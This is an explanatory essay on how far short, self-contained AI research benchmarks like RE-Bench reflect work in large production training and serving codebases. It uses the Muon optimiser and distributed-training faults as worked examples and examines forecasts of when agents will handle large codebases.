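# Small starter scripts and large production codebases in tests of AI research ability

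## What the tests supply and what laboratories work in

An AI R&D task is a test in which an AI agent does machine learning research or engineering and is scored on the result. The agent is a language model that works in steps, such as running a command, reading the output and editing a file. AI developers and forecasters use these tasks to judge how much AI systems can speed up or take over the work of building their successors.

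Many of these tests begin from starter code, a short working program that the evaluator supplies along with a way of scoring changes to it. Engineers at an AI company mostly work in a production codebase, the shared code that trains or serves the company's real models and that many people maintain. This code is stored in repositories (sets of files versioned together) and runs across many machines. An agent that does well on a short program may not do well in a production codebase, so the meaning of a high score depends on how much these differences affect the agent's performance.

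### A task and its size

Discussions of this question usually start from RE-Bench, a suite of seven research-engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Agents and human experts both get up to 8 hours per attempt, according to the benchmark comparison in *Infrathon* (2026).

One of the seven is "Optimize LLM Foundry". The agent receives a script that finetunes a language model, which means training an existing model a little further on new data, and must make the script run as fast as possible without changing its behaviour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the score as the logarithm of the time the optimised script takes to finetune the model on 1,000 datapoints. Equal proportional gains therefore count equally, so cutting the time from eight minutes to four earns as much as cutting it from four to two. Nobody else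 depends on the script, so the agent doesn't have to consider other users.

Another task in the suite shows how little compute such research can involve. The agent must predict the best trade-off between a model's width and its number of training steps for a training run of 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations. It may experiment only with runs below 10<sup>16</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre graphics processor (GPU), peaks at roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that speed the full run would take under ten minutes and each experiment less than ten seconds. Real programs run well below peak speed, but the work would still fit into an afternoon.

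The best-known estimate of the size of the code comes from Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, which forecasts when AI systems will match the best engineers at AI companies. They define saturation of RE-Bench as an average score of 1.5, which is about what they think the best human could reach in 8 hours and better than roughly 95% of human attempts. They estimate that reaching this score takes a median of about 250 modified lines, in files that total about 500 lines. They exclude two of the seven tasks, including one on training trade-offs, which they leave out because a lucky guess can score well. The other 8-hour tasks in METR's wider collection are of similar size. Lifland and Jurkovic say the ratio of total to modified lines is small because of a deliberate emphasis on tasks that need little background.

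### The size of production code

Open-source libraries give the best public idea of the code that surrounds a change in a real system. *TorchTitan* (2024) gives line counts for Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and TorchTitan, three libraries that train large language models. LMSYS, the organisation behind the SGLang engine, has published a count for serving (running a finished model for its users). Its *Mini-SGLang* (2025) compares the full engine with a small version for learners and researchers.

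| Code | Lines | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Files modified in a median RE-Bench solution | about 500 | Lifland and Jurkovic |
| Mini-SGLang | 5,000 | LMSYS |
| TorchTitan | 7,000 core, 9,000 in all | *TorchTitan* |
| DeepSpeed | 94,000 core, 194,000 in all | *TorchTitan* |
| Megatron-LM | 93,000 core, 269,000 in all | *TorchTitan* |
| SGLang | nearly 300,000 (Python) | LMSYS |

Both counts leave out code that the programs rely on. TorchTitan's developers made their count to show how compact the library is, and it excludes PyTorch, the general machine learning framework that provides much of the machinery TorchTitan uses. The RE-Bench figure covers only the files a solution changes, and those scripts also import libraries.

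The available figures for vLLM, another widely used serving engine, measure how fast its code changes. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that the project merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, or about 64 a day. An engineer who took a week off would come back to about 450 new changes.

None of this measures a frontier laboratory's own code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish the repositories in which they train their leading models, and no line count or test time for those repositories appears to be public. Estimates based on open libraries could be too high or too low. By Luu's figures, vLLM supports more than 600 types of accelerator, and a laboratory that runs on two or three kinds of chip can do without most of that support. But a laboratory also has to maintain data preparation and evaluation code that a training library leaves to its users. Lifland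 and Jurkovic use 500,000 lines as part of a milestone, which an agent passes by modifying more than 20,000 lines in files of that total size. They did not measure a repository. Dan Schwarz, whose company FutureSearch contributed to the same forecast, regards changes on that scale as different in kind from small ones and expects agents to take longer to reach the milestone.

The edits differ much less in size than the codebases do. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) builds 53 tasks from recent changes to SGLang, and some tasks combine several pull requests (proposed changes that are reviewed before they join the repository). The median reference solution changes 553 lines across seven files. That is about twice the RE-Bench figure, but the codebase is some 600 times as large as the files a RE-Bench solution touches. The two studies counted slightly differently, but the gap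 between these ratios is too large for that to change the comparison. Most of what a short task leaves out is code that the engineer never edits but has to understand, or at least avoid breaking.

Much of that surrounding code handles distributed training, which means training one model on many processors at once. The simplest method gives every processor a full copy of the model and a different slice of the data, then averages the gradients (the corrections to the model's weights) after each step. Large models don't fit on one processor, so engineers split the model as well. Fully sharded data parallelism spreads the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running statistics over all the processors, which fetch the pieces they need just before using them. Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices inside a layer and needs very fast links, so engineers usually keep it within one machine.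 Pipeline parallelism gives each group of processors a run of consecutive layers and passes small batches from one group to the next. Context parallelism divides a long text among processors. TorchTitan combines these four methods, and they have to be consistent with one another about which processor holds what.

### Four differences that usually arrive together

A laboratory's repository differs from a RE-Bench task in the number of lines of code, the worker's familiarity with the code, the number of machines, and the speed and clarity of feedback. These four can vary separately, and an agent might cope with one and fail at another, although people tend to call them all "codebase size".

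The number of lines determines how much there is to search. *Stratum* (2026) measures repositories in tokens, the word fragments that language models read, and counts 4.8 million in the machine learning library scikit-learn and 0.27 million in Flask, a small web framework. Size is a rough guide at best, because a change can affect one file or dozens. *AXLearn* (2025) gives an example from Megatron-LM, where the settings for rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position in a text, must pass through a series of modules before they reach the attention layer that uses them.

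Codebase familiarity is what a person or agent knows of a repository's structure, conventions and history before starting. It depends on the worker as much as on the code, so a maintainer may find her way around 200,000 lines more easily than a newcomer would around 5,000. Some of this knowledge isn't written down. LMSYS warns that adding new logic to a framework like SGLang can break "implicit invariants", unstated rules that the rest of the code depends on, and cause subtle bugs. Researchers have tried to measure how much time familiarity saves, but they can't do so with a test whose code is new to everyone.

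The size of a codebase doesn't determine how many machines it uses. TorchTitan has only 9,000 lines but is built to spread training over thousands of GPUs. SWE-Serve uses a large codebase, but each of its tasks runs on CPUs or a single H100. This includes its four tasks about distributed execution and scheduling, so an agent can pass them without running code across multiple GPUs.

Feedback comes much faster in RE-Bench than in vLLM. RE-Bench lets a contestant run the scoring function at any time, and the FutureSearch forecasters note in Lifland and Jurkovic's appendix that agents ran it 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. In vLLM, the automatic tests for a change take one to two hours on average. An agent that improves its score by trying something every two minutes would have to work very differently on vLLM.

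The verdict may also be wrong, or at least incomplete. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, classified 929 bugs from five engines, including vLLM and DeepSpeed, and found that over 35% had symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong output or abnormal slowness. According to Luu, version 0.20.0 of vLLM was released in May 2026 and needed two emergency patches within days, one of them for a fault that broke a model only when it was split across several GPUs of one type. The project's tests had missed both problems.

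Training code is even harder to check, because a faulty run can still produce a plausible model. The TorchTitan developers test combinations of techniques by training an 8-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps and comparing its loss, a running measure of prediction error, with that of a simpler setup they assume to be correct.

In practice, the four differences don't always occur together. In *VibeServe*, Kamahori, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write entire serving systems, by default from an empty repository. The user supplied a slow but accurate reference implementation, a script to check accuracy, a benchmark to optimise and written instructions. After 60 rounds on one standard model and a single H100, the system's performance was close to vLLM's. So agents can now produce a large and competitive piece of infrastructure when they have no inherited code to learn and can measure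 whether each change helped. This is good evidence that they can build a system, but much weaker evidence that they can work on one that a few hundred other people are changing at the same time. It also means that a low score on a repository task doesn't by itself show that the length of the code was the obstacle.

### Why evaluators keep the tasks small

Evaluators have practical reasons for using short, self-contained tasks, and reproducibility may be the most pressing. A score is of little use if the same solution can pass one day and fail the next. Luu recalls a vLLM test that passed on a Monday and failed that Wednesday because an outside library had released a new version in between, and the team spent hours finding the cause. To guard against this, Williams and colleagues checked that each of their tasks failed on the unchanged repository and passed with the reference solution, and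 repeated this on several machines for tasks that depended on speed. Only 53 of 156 candidate tasks passed the full screening. They also replaced 17 broad tasks with narrower ones, so even a benchmark meant to represent production work ended up with smaller tasks. *MLOps-Bench* (2026) draws its tasks from 31 machine learning repositories, chosen partly for "buildability" and "manageable audit size".

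Cost also favors tests that need little hardware. At its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5 cost an average of $17.40 per SWE-Serve task. Three attempts at each of 53 tasks come to almost $2,800 for one setting of one model, and Williams and colleagues tested 31 settings across 11 models, most of them cheaper. Those runs needed at most one GPU each. A task that needed 64 GPUs for the same length of time would multiply the hardware bill by 64, and repeating runs to check whether a result was luck would add to that.

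Human baselines are also easier to collect with short starter code, because an evaluator who hires outside experts for a day gets people who have never seen the code. Even on RE-Bench's short scripts, the median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. If the starter code had been Megatron-LM, the experts would probably have spent much of those eight hours reading it. Short code that is new to everyone makes the comparison between person and agent roughly fair, but it excludes the person an agent would have to match inside a laboratory, someone who has worked in the repository for two years.

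Some real research is done in codebases as small as these starter scripts, which is a better reason to test with them than convenience. nanoGPT, a teaching and research codebase by Andrej Karpathy, trains a small GPT model with a few hundred lines for the model and a few hundred more for the training loop, and researchers use it to try out ideas about architectures and optimisers. One of the suites that *Infrathon* compares treats a complete nanoGPT training run as a test of a whole system. Mini-SGLang began as a research prototype because its developers wanted to test ideas without "spending weeks handling a full-scale codebase". LMSYS reports that it performed nearly identically to the full engine in a test on four GPUs. Researchers trying out ideas normally work with a few hundred or a few thousand lines, and a RE-Bench task imitates that work reasonably well. An idea that succeeds in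 the 5,000-line Mini-SGLang still has to be added to the 300,000-line SGLang before most SGLang users benefit.

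## How a large training codebase changes navigation, integration and debugging

Moving an idea from a small codebase into a large one can take more work than first trying it out. Muon, a recent optimiser for neural networks, is a good example because researchers have published both the short algorithm and much of the engineering it needed in large training systems.

An optimiser is the part of a training program that turns gradients into changes to the model's weights. AdamW, which has been the standard choice for language models, sets the size of each weight's next step using two running averages, one of the weight's recent gradients and one of their squares. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), most of them at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, compared the two optimisers on models of roughly 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters.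 In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, they found that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the computation. A reduction of that size gives a laboratory a strong reason to ask an engineer, or an agent, to switch to Muon.

### A short function on one device

For each weight matrix W, Muon keeps a momentum matrix M, which is a decaying sum of past gradients. At step t the script computes:

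M<sub>t</sub> = μM<sub>t−1</sub> + G<sub>t</sub>

O<sub>t</sub> = orthogonalise(M<sub>t</sub>)

W<sub>t</sub> = W<sub>t−1</sub> − ηO<sub>t</sub>

Here G is the gradient, η is the learning rate and μ is usually 0.95. A matrix stretches space by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Orthogonalising the matrix keeps the directions but sets every singular value to 1, so a few directions don't dominate the update.

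Muon approximates this with Newton–Schulz iteration. The script divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries to get a starting matrix X, then replaces X with aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X five times, where a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. The product XXᵀ combines every row with every other row, so each entry of the final X depends on the whole matrix.

All this fits into a function of perhaps fifteen lines. On a single device, the script needs little else besides a rule that keeps some weights on AdamW. An agent can write the code, run it and read the loss within minutes.

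### No device holds the whole matrix

Large training runs divide the optimiser's running statistics among many devices to save memory. The simplest version, ZeRO-1, works well for AdamW because each weight's update depends only on that weight's own history. A device with an eighth of the weights can therefore compute the same update for them as a single machine would, but it can't do this with Muon.

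If two devices each hold one row of a momentum matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), orthogonalising each row separately only rescales it to length 1. The devices produce (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). The rows of an orthogonal matrix are perpendicular, so their dot product is zero, but the dot product of these two rows is 0.71.

| Matrix | Rows | Dot product of rows | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
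| Momentum | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 |
| Each row orthogonalised alone | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 1.31 and 0.54 |
| Whole matrix orthogonalised | (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89) | 0 | 1 and 1 |

The momentum stretches one direction 2.6 times as much as the other. Processing it row by row only reduces that ratio to 2.4, so the update keeps nearly all of the imbalance that Muon is meant to remove. The run doesn't crash, because each device receives and returns valid numbers in the right shape, but the optimiser is no longer Muon. Larger pieces have the same problem. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) notes that a device can't in general orthogonalise a block of rows or columns in isolation.

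Liu and colleagues solved this with a method they call Distributed Muon:

1. Each device receives its slice of the combined gradient and adds it to its slice of the momentum.
2. The devices that share a matrix exchange slices until each has the full momentum matrix.
3. Each of them runs Newton–Schulz on the full matrix.
4. Each keeps the part of the result that matches its own slice of the weights and discards the rest.
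5. Each updates its slice, and the devices then share the new weights.

The exchange in step 2 adds at most 25% to the optimiser's communication. AdamW moves 8 bytes per weight, 4 for the gradient and 4 for the updated weight, and Muon adds 2 bytes of momentum. Muon uses somewhat less memory than AdamW because it stores one running statistic per weight instead of two.

This gives the right answer but makes many devices repeat the same calculation, as the *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025) notes. The waste grows with the size of the cluster. *Dion* (2025) considers the layout Meta published for Llama 3 405B, which splits matrices 8 ways by tensor parallelism and 128 ways by sharding, for a total of 1,024 processors. An earlier estimate put Muon's extra computation at 0.5% for a run of that size, but this holds only if the processors share the work instead of repeating it.

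Several teams have since found ways to split this work across devices. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports first having devices take turns, each collecting some of the matrices, computing their updates and sending the results back. On many machines the overlapping transfers congested the network, so the team switched to one coordinated exchange among all the devices. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes giving each matrix an owner GPU, starting with the matrices that need the most computation and assigning each to the least busy GPU. This roughly halved the time of the optimiser step in the final training run. The best design depends on the network and on how the run splits its model, neither of which matters in a one-GPU script.

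### Finding the code that assumes AdamW

Navigation means finding all the code that a change affects, including code the engineer will never edit. A text search for "AdamW" would find the line that creates the optimiser, but it could easily miss a routine that cuts a gradient buffer at an arbitrary element, because that routine doesn't need to name the optimiser. The cut is harmless with an optimiser that updates each weight independently, as AdamW does, but it is wrong if the new optimiser needs whole matrices.

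The engineer first has to decide which weights Muon should handle. Liu and colleagues kept AdamW for the normalisation weights, the embedding table (which turns tokens into vectors) and the output layer. The embedding table and output layer are matrices too, so a rule that assigns Muon to every two-dimensional weight would wrongly include them. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that in models that mix attention with Mamba layers, an alternative way of processing sequences, the Mamba convolution weights trained better with AdamW. An engineer can check the weights by eye in a small script with one model, but a shared repository may define dozens of models in different files, and each needs the right assignment.

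Matrix shapes cause a less obvious problem. The typical size of a Muon update depends on the longer side of the matrix, so Liu and colleagues multiply each update by 0.2 times the square root of that side. Suppose a run splits a 16,384 by 4,096 matrix by rows over eight devices, so that each device holds a 2,048 by 4,096 piece. The correct square root is √16,384, or 128, but the local piece gives √4,096, or 64. Code that used the local shape by mistake would halve every update to that matrix without raising an error. The mistake would have no effect on a single device, where the local and full shapes are the same.

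Other parts of the system must match the way the optimiser divides its work among GPUs. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes a design for Megatron-LM's core library in which the gradient buffer must be divided in the same way as the optimiser state, so that each GPU's slice contains exactly the gradients for the matrices it will update. The order of two lines of code can also matter. In *Training with Confidence* (2025), Jiang, Zhou and colleagues traced a case in which a model stopped learning after a user adapted a working program for several GPUs. The user had created the optimiser before wrapping the model for distributed training. The wrapper flattened the weights into new ones, but the optimiser still pointed to the old ones.

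The search for a bug can also extend beyond the repository. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training code before teams rely on it. The system found 61 problems across five models and three frameworks, 27 of them in libraries that the frameworks depended on.

An agent can read far faster than a person, so the amount of text may not slow it down much. Several benchmarks now measure how well agents find relevant code. Muon suggests that it is harder to recognise when a passage depends on an assumption nobody wrote down.

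### Getting the change into shared code

Once the new optimiser, Muon, computes the right updates, the engineer still has to add it to code that other people are using. The change needs a setting that turns Muon on and a default that leaves existing runs unchanged. For each way of splitting a model across devices, the code must either support Muon or stop with a clear error.

Those combinations need separate work. A test of Muon in DeepSpeed, published on PyTorch's website, used ZeRO stage 2, which divides the optimiser state and gradients among devices but leaves each device a full copy of the weights. Stage 3 also divides the weights, and *MatrixFSDP* (2026) describes a different design for it. *MatrixFSDP* also lists three Muon modes in Megatron's core library: every device repeats the work, the devices share it, or each block is handled separately as an approximation. The third mode is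 a milder version of the row-by-row shortcut that people choose on purpose, so a reviewer who finds it in a pull request has to know what the team intended before calling it a bug.

Checkpoints, the saved states from which a run can resume, also have to change. The same file now holds AdamW's two statistics and Muon's one, and the code that saves, loads and converts checkpoints must handle both. Mistakes here are easy to miss. All five resume faults that Wen and colleagues found were silent errors, which let a run continue but make its result wrong. In one, an optimiser didn't restore its step count, and the loss after the restart differed by up to 3.7% from that of a run that had never stopped. Repeating the uninterrupted run changed the loss by no more than 0.02%.

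Other teams may have good reasons to stay with AdamW. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the public model Qwen2.5-7B with each optimiser, the Muon version scored 0.3 to 4 points lower than the AdamW version on all four benchmarks. They saw little benefit from fine-tuning with Muon unless the model had also been pretrained with it. A team that fine-tunes older models would therefore want the merge to preserve the old behaviour, even if the pretraining team wanted to remove it.

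Some tests can check that the old behaviour is preserved. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that engineers may roll a run back a few steps after an engineering change and check that its loss repeats bit for bit. Such a test would catch a Muon patch that disturbed existing AdamW runs. It couldn't validate the Muon path, because the numbers there are supposed to change. To test that path, the engineer needs a trusted single-device version to compare against, a tolerance for rounding differences, and a longer run to see whether the model still learns.

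The code also changes while models are training on it. Wan and colleagues show a job on 1,000 GPUs that stopped and restarted repeatedly, making 28 runs in ten days, partly because of faults and partly because engineers kept changing the algorithm and the system. On two large pretraining jobs, such changes raised the share of the hardware's computing capacity in use to 1.25 and 1.58 times its starting level. They also mean that a new fault can come from any of several recent changes or from an unrelated cause.

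### A wrong loss on two devices

Training code reports a mean loss per token and computes gradients from it. Suppose one device has a batch of 100 tokens with a mean loss of 4, and another has 900 tokens with a mean loss of 2. Averaging the two means gives (4 + 2) / 2 = 3.0. Weighting every token equally gives (100 × 4 + 900 × 2) / 1,000 = 2.2, the same loss that one device would report for all 1,000 tokens.

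The error affects what the model learns as well as the loss on the chart. With averaged means, each token in the small batch has a weight of 1/200 and each token in the large batch a weight of 1/1,800, so a token in the small batch counts nine times as much in training. The loss still falls because the model is fitting real text, and without a correct run to compare with, an engineer has no reason to expect 2.2 instead of 3.0.

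A test on one device cannot reveal this fault if it processes a single batch per step, because there is only one mean and the two formulas always give the same result. Adding a second device doesn't help if both receive the same number of tokens, as they would in a test that uses fixed-length text. The test needs at least two batches with different numbers of tokens.

A single device can meet those conditions through gradient accumulation, which processes several small batches in turn before making one update. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes this mistake in Transformers, its widely used model library. The code averaged the mean losses of the small batches instead of dividing the total loss by the total number of tokens. According to Unsloth, a developer of fine-tuning software, someone first noticed the problem in 2021, and another user rediscovered it in October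 2024. Many people read and ran the code between those dates. In *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, muellerzr (2024) recalls that most training frameworks had similar problems.

With two devices, the repair depends on code elsewhere. The devices must first add up their token counts, which takes an extra exchange. Many frameworks then average the gradients across devices, so the new code must multiply by the number of devices to cancel the division. The small batch contributes 2 × 400 / 1,000 = 0.8 and the large one 2 × 1,800 / 1,000 = 3.6, and their average is the correct 2.2. An engineer who didn't know about the later averaging would leave out the factor of two and halve every gradient. AdamW and Muon both rescale their updates, so they would also largely hide that mistake.

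### What studies of real runs have found

Wan and colleagues provide the largest count of training faults. Their table covers 778,135 jobs over three months on ByteDance's platform, and its entries add up to about 55,400 incidents. In roughly 39,700 of them, an error message or exit code pointed towards the fault. About 6,100 more were "implicit" failures, such as a job that hung or slowed down, or a loss that stopped being a valid number. In the remaining 9,582, engineers deliberately stopped jobs to change code or data.

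Diagnosis times vary widely. An explicit failure typically took about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. One communication hang took more than an hour and a half to diagnose manually, and engineers needed over eight hours of stress tests to find the machines responsible for one silent hardware fault. ByteDance's automated system reduced the average time to resolve a GPU software error to 93 seconds, but resolving an invalid loss still took about 71 minutes.

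Part of the difficulty is that bad code and bad hardware can produce the same symptoms. Wan and colleagues traced three kinds of failure over one month in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs:

| Symptom | Infrastructure | User code |
|---|---|---|
| Job hangs | 21 | 5 |
| Illegal memory access | 21 | 41 |
| Invalid numbers in the loss | 3 | 1 |

Someone debugging a starter script can usually assume that the processor works, but in these large jobs that assumption would have been wrong about half the time. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), also about ByteDance's clusters, adds that some faulty GPUs pass general stress tests and fail only on particular training data, so its diagnostic system uses the same input to replay the job that went wrong.

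Failures become routine when training runs are large. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs over 54 days in 2024, and Wan and colleagues cite an average of one interruption every 2.78 hours, which works out to about 470 in total. Most failures at ByteDance were quick to fix, but the hard ones could take an engineer days. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 428 failures on another company's platform, where diagnosing an escalated failure took 34.7 hours on average. That average covers only failures that someone had already found too hard to handle routinely.

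Most silent errors don't appear in failure logs, because they don't stop the training run. Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent errors with known causes. User code and training frameworks each accounted for 32% of them, and the rest came mainly from mathematical operations, hardware and compilers. These cases were all well documented and eventually solved, so the shares may not hold for silent errors in general.

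Jiang and colleagues' main example involves the same kind of code as the Muon change. In 2022 developers trained the language model BLOOM-176B on 384 GPUs. Tensor parallelism split the large layers, but every GPU kept its own copy of the small normalisation layers. Because of a bug, DeepSpeed's optimiser limited oversized gradients for those copies on the first GPU only, and the copies slowly drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers noticed the problem after ten days, while investigating another error. Jiang and colleagues report in their paper that merging the weights and limiting the damage took nine more days, but in their slides they give four days for diagnosis and repair.

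Watching the loss more closely would probably not have helped. Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 silent errors, and monitors based on loss, accuracy and gradient size caught only two of them. Their own tool, TrainCheck, caught 18, each within one training step of the trigger. It learns rules from working programs, such as "copies of a weight on different GPUs stay identical", and checks them as the job runs.

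Wen and colleagues report something similar from Amazon. Of their 61 problems, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of those occurred in runs that passed the checks on whole-run behaviour. In one case, the code that loaded a model transposed a set of matrices in all of the model's 32 experts. The matrices were square, so their shapes still matched. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell steadily as it would in a normal run. In another case, which could not have occurred on a single device, a framework with eight-way tensor parallelism summed a gradient that it had already summed, making it eight times too large.

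It is less clear how many machines are needed to expose such faults. Wan and colleagues warn that small tests miss errors that appear only in real production conditions. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, also say that errors in parallel training code are hard to expose through testing. Yet Jiang and colleagues reproduced their 20 errors with one or two servers, the larger of which had eight modest GPUs. Wen and colleagues found many of their problems by running one training step on the first few layers of a model. These tests worked because they compared detailed results with a trusted reference or a known rule. Exposing hangs between machines and network congestion still requires several machines. But many faults that don't appear when a script runs on one device should appear on eight, if the tester knows what to compare.

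### Agents and training faults

Agents already diagnose training faults at Amazon under human supervision. In Plumbline, a coding agent decides which checks to run, forms a hypothesis about a failure and looks for the least demanding test that could rule it out. The agent can't change the rules for passing a check. A human reviewer approves its plan and confirms each problem. Of the 61 diagnoses, 50 identified the code responsible.

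One of them began when a job on eight machines ran out of memory. The agent's logs showed that every device in the last stage had requested hundreds of gigabytes at once, but they didn't identify the operation responsible. A single-machine check reproduced the error in about three minutes. Reading the code revealed an attention operation whose memory use grew much faster than the length of the text, and a formula for that memory use matched all 16 logged requests exactly.

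This is a good sign for agents, but Wen and colleagues describe a working system, not a controlled test. They don't give a success rate for an agent without the checks or without the reviewer. The 61 also wouldn't include any silent fault that the checks missed.

More controlled results come from related kinds of software. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses silent errors in engines that serve finished models. The system runs the faulty engine alongside a correct one and compares their intermediate results. On a benchmark of real errors, it identified the cause in 80% of cases with one attempt and 88% with five. This method is easier to apply to serving than to training, because a correct implementation of the same model often exists. A laboratory training a new architecture may have nothing to compare with.

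Other benchmarks cover distributed software in general. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DistDebug-Bench*, gave agents 120 real bugs from 11 systems and found large gaps, including what they call "tunnel vision". *DDBench* (2026) asks agents to repair 60 bugs from 13 systems and describes this as substantially harder than repairing a single-process program. Many of those bugs depend on the order of events, such as whether a timeout fires before or after a message arrives. The averaged loss is wrong every time, so an agent might find that bug easier to reproduce but harder to notice. Results on one kind of bug may be a poor guide to results on the other.

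There appears to be no public controlled test of how well agents handle faults in language model training, although OpenAI has an internal one, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, based on problems that delayed its own research. Hardware costs needn't prevent a public test, since eight modest GPUs were enough for Jiang and colleagues. An evaluator could plant an error like the averaged loss in a real framework, give the agent a small multi-GPU machine and ask it to train a model. The evaluator would have to avoid mentioning a bug, because the developers of BLOOM spent ten days without knowing they had one.

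## Forecasts of how long the step to large codebases will take

Without waiting for better tests, forecasters have estimated how long agents will need to master large codebases. The best-known estimate comes from Lifland and Jurkovic, whose April 2025 forecast supports AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. They estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that could do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, but 30 times as fast. The company could run 30 of these agents for every human research engineer with 5% of its computing power.

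One of their two methods begins when agents saturate RE-Bench and lists what those agents would still be unable to do. Each missing ability is a step with its own milestone, and every milestone is harder than the one before. The forecasters estimated how many months each step would take at the 2024 pace of AI progress, then added the steps together. FutureSearch made separate estimates. The medians, in months, were:

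| Step | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases ("engineering complexity") | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland and Jurkovic both gave an 80% range of 0.5 to 18 months for the step to large codebases, and FutureSearch gave 2.4 to 33.9 months. FutureSearch's median falls within Lifland and Jurkovic's range, and their medians fall within FutureSearch's, so the forecasts disagree less than the medians alone suggest.

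The step is also a small part of the whole forecast. Lifland's medians for all the steps sum to about 42 months and FutureSearch's to about 75, though medians don't strictly add up. If Lifland's median for this step were nine months instead of three, his total would grow by only about 14%.

### What the agent would have to do

Before this step, an agent can complete projects that take a person about a month and require changing up to 10,000 lines of code, in files totaling up to 20,000 lines. After it, the agent can change more than 20,000 lines in files totaling more than 500,000 lines. Both milestones require an 80% success rate on a wide variety of AI R&D projects, at the same cost and speed as a human.

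The agent still gets clear instructions, unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code) and other reliable feedback. This help removes much of the difficulty of working in a training codebase. For example, a test with the correct loss for two unequal batches would immediately expose the averaging mistake. Work without such help comes in the forecast's next step, which Schwarz, writing for FutureSearch, calls the biggest point of disagreement.

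A fairer estimate of how long it will take to get from self-contained tasks to a laboratory's own code would therefore add up four rows of the table, from large codebases to the company's own projects. The total is about 12 months for Lifland, 8 for Jurkovic and 34 for FutureSearch. No row deals separately with running code on many machines.

### How Lifland reached three months

Lifland treats the size of a change as another quantity that grows along with the time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete. His calculation has five parts:

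1. Modified lines double, from 10,000 to 20,000. The total length of the modified files rises 25-fold, from 20,000 lines to 500,000.
2. He guesses that modified lines matter more to difficulty, so he treats the two increases together as a fourfold increase in size.
3. Fourfold growth is two doublings. In METR's tasks, both line counts rise in proportion to the time horizon, which was doubling about every four months in 2025. He expects a doubling to take three months by the time agents reach this step, which gives six months.
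4. He halves this to three months. METR's longer tasks are harder in several ways at once, and he expects faster progress if only the number of lines grows.
5. He divides and multiplies by six to get the range of 0.5 to 18 months.

The best argument for a short step is that the agent would already be very capable when it began. An agent that can finish a month-long project can plan, keep track of its work and recover from mistakes. Lifland doesn't think such an agent would find much larger codebases difficult. He also argues that already knowing a codebase matters less on long tasks, because the worker has time to learn the code.

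### Why FutureSearch expected eleven

Schwarz argues that changes this large are too far outside the data for an extrapolation to deserve much confidence. The milestone's files are a thousand times as long as those in a typical RE-Bench solution. METR's trend also rested on few data points at the time.

He also argues that if agents can't learn to make these changes from smaller examples, developers may need synthetic data, artificially made examples of a good 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line codebase. On the related problem of feedback, Schwarz points out that when a task takes a person six months, creating or verifying examples of it could take about as long. FutureSearch allowed for a significant delay while developers got synthetic data to work.

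The forecasters also note that an agent might have to understand a million lines to make the necessary changes. Muon gives some support to this worry, since the code that makes the new optimiser fail may be in a file the engineer hadn't planned to edit. But even if large changes do differ in kind, we don't know how long agents will take to learn to make them. An agent with good search tools might need no new training, or the missing skill might take years to develop, so the figure of eleven months is as much a judgement as the figure of three.

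### Problems with the numbers

The starting point of the calculation doesn't follow from the forecast's own figures. Lifland and Jurkovic count a month as 160 working hours, 20 times as long as an 8-hour task. They say both line counts grow in proportion to task length, starting from about 250 modified lines and 500 lines in total. Twentyfold growth gives 5,000 and 10,000 lines, but the milestone uses 10,000 and 20,000. They may have had other data in mind, because they mention a rough extrapolation that also reached about 10,000 lines. If the lower figures are right, the step to large codebases needs one more doubling.

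The text also gives two values for the growth in modified lines, "1x" in the description of the milestone and "2x" in Lifland's calculation. Going from 10,000 lines to 20,000 is a doubling, so "1x", which would mean no growth, is probably a mistake.

A bigger uncertainty is how to combine the two line counts. Lifland gives no formula for turning a twofold and a 25-fold increase into a fourfold one. A weighted geometric mean gives that result if modified lines get about 73% of the weight. With that formula, it is easy to see how much each assumption matters:

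| Assumption | Effective growth | Months before halving | Months after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's calculation | 4× | 6 | 3 |
| Modified lines don't grow | 2.4× | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Both counts get equal weight | 7.1× | 8.5 | 4.2 |
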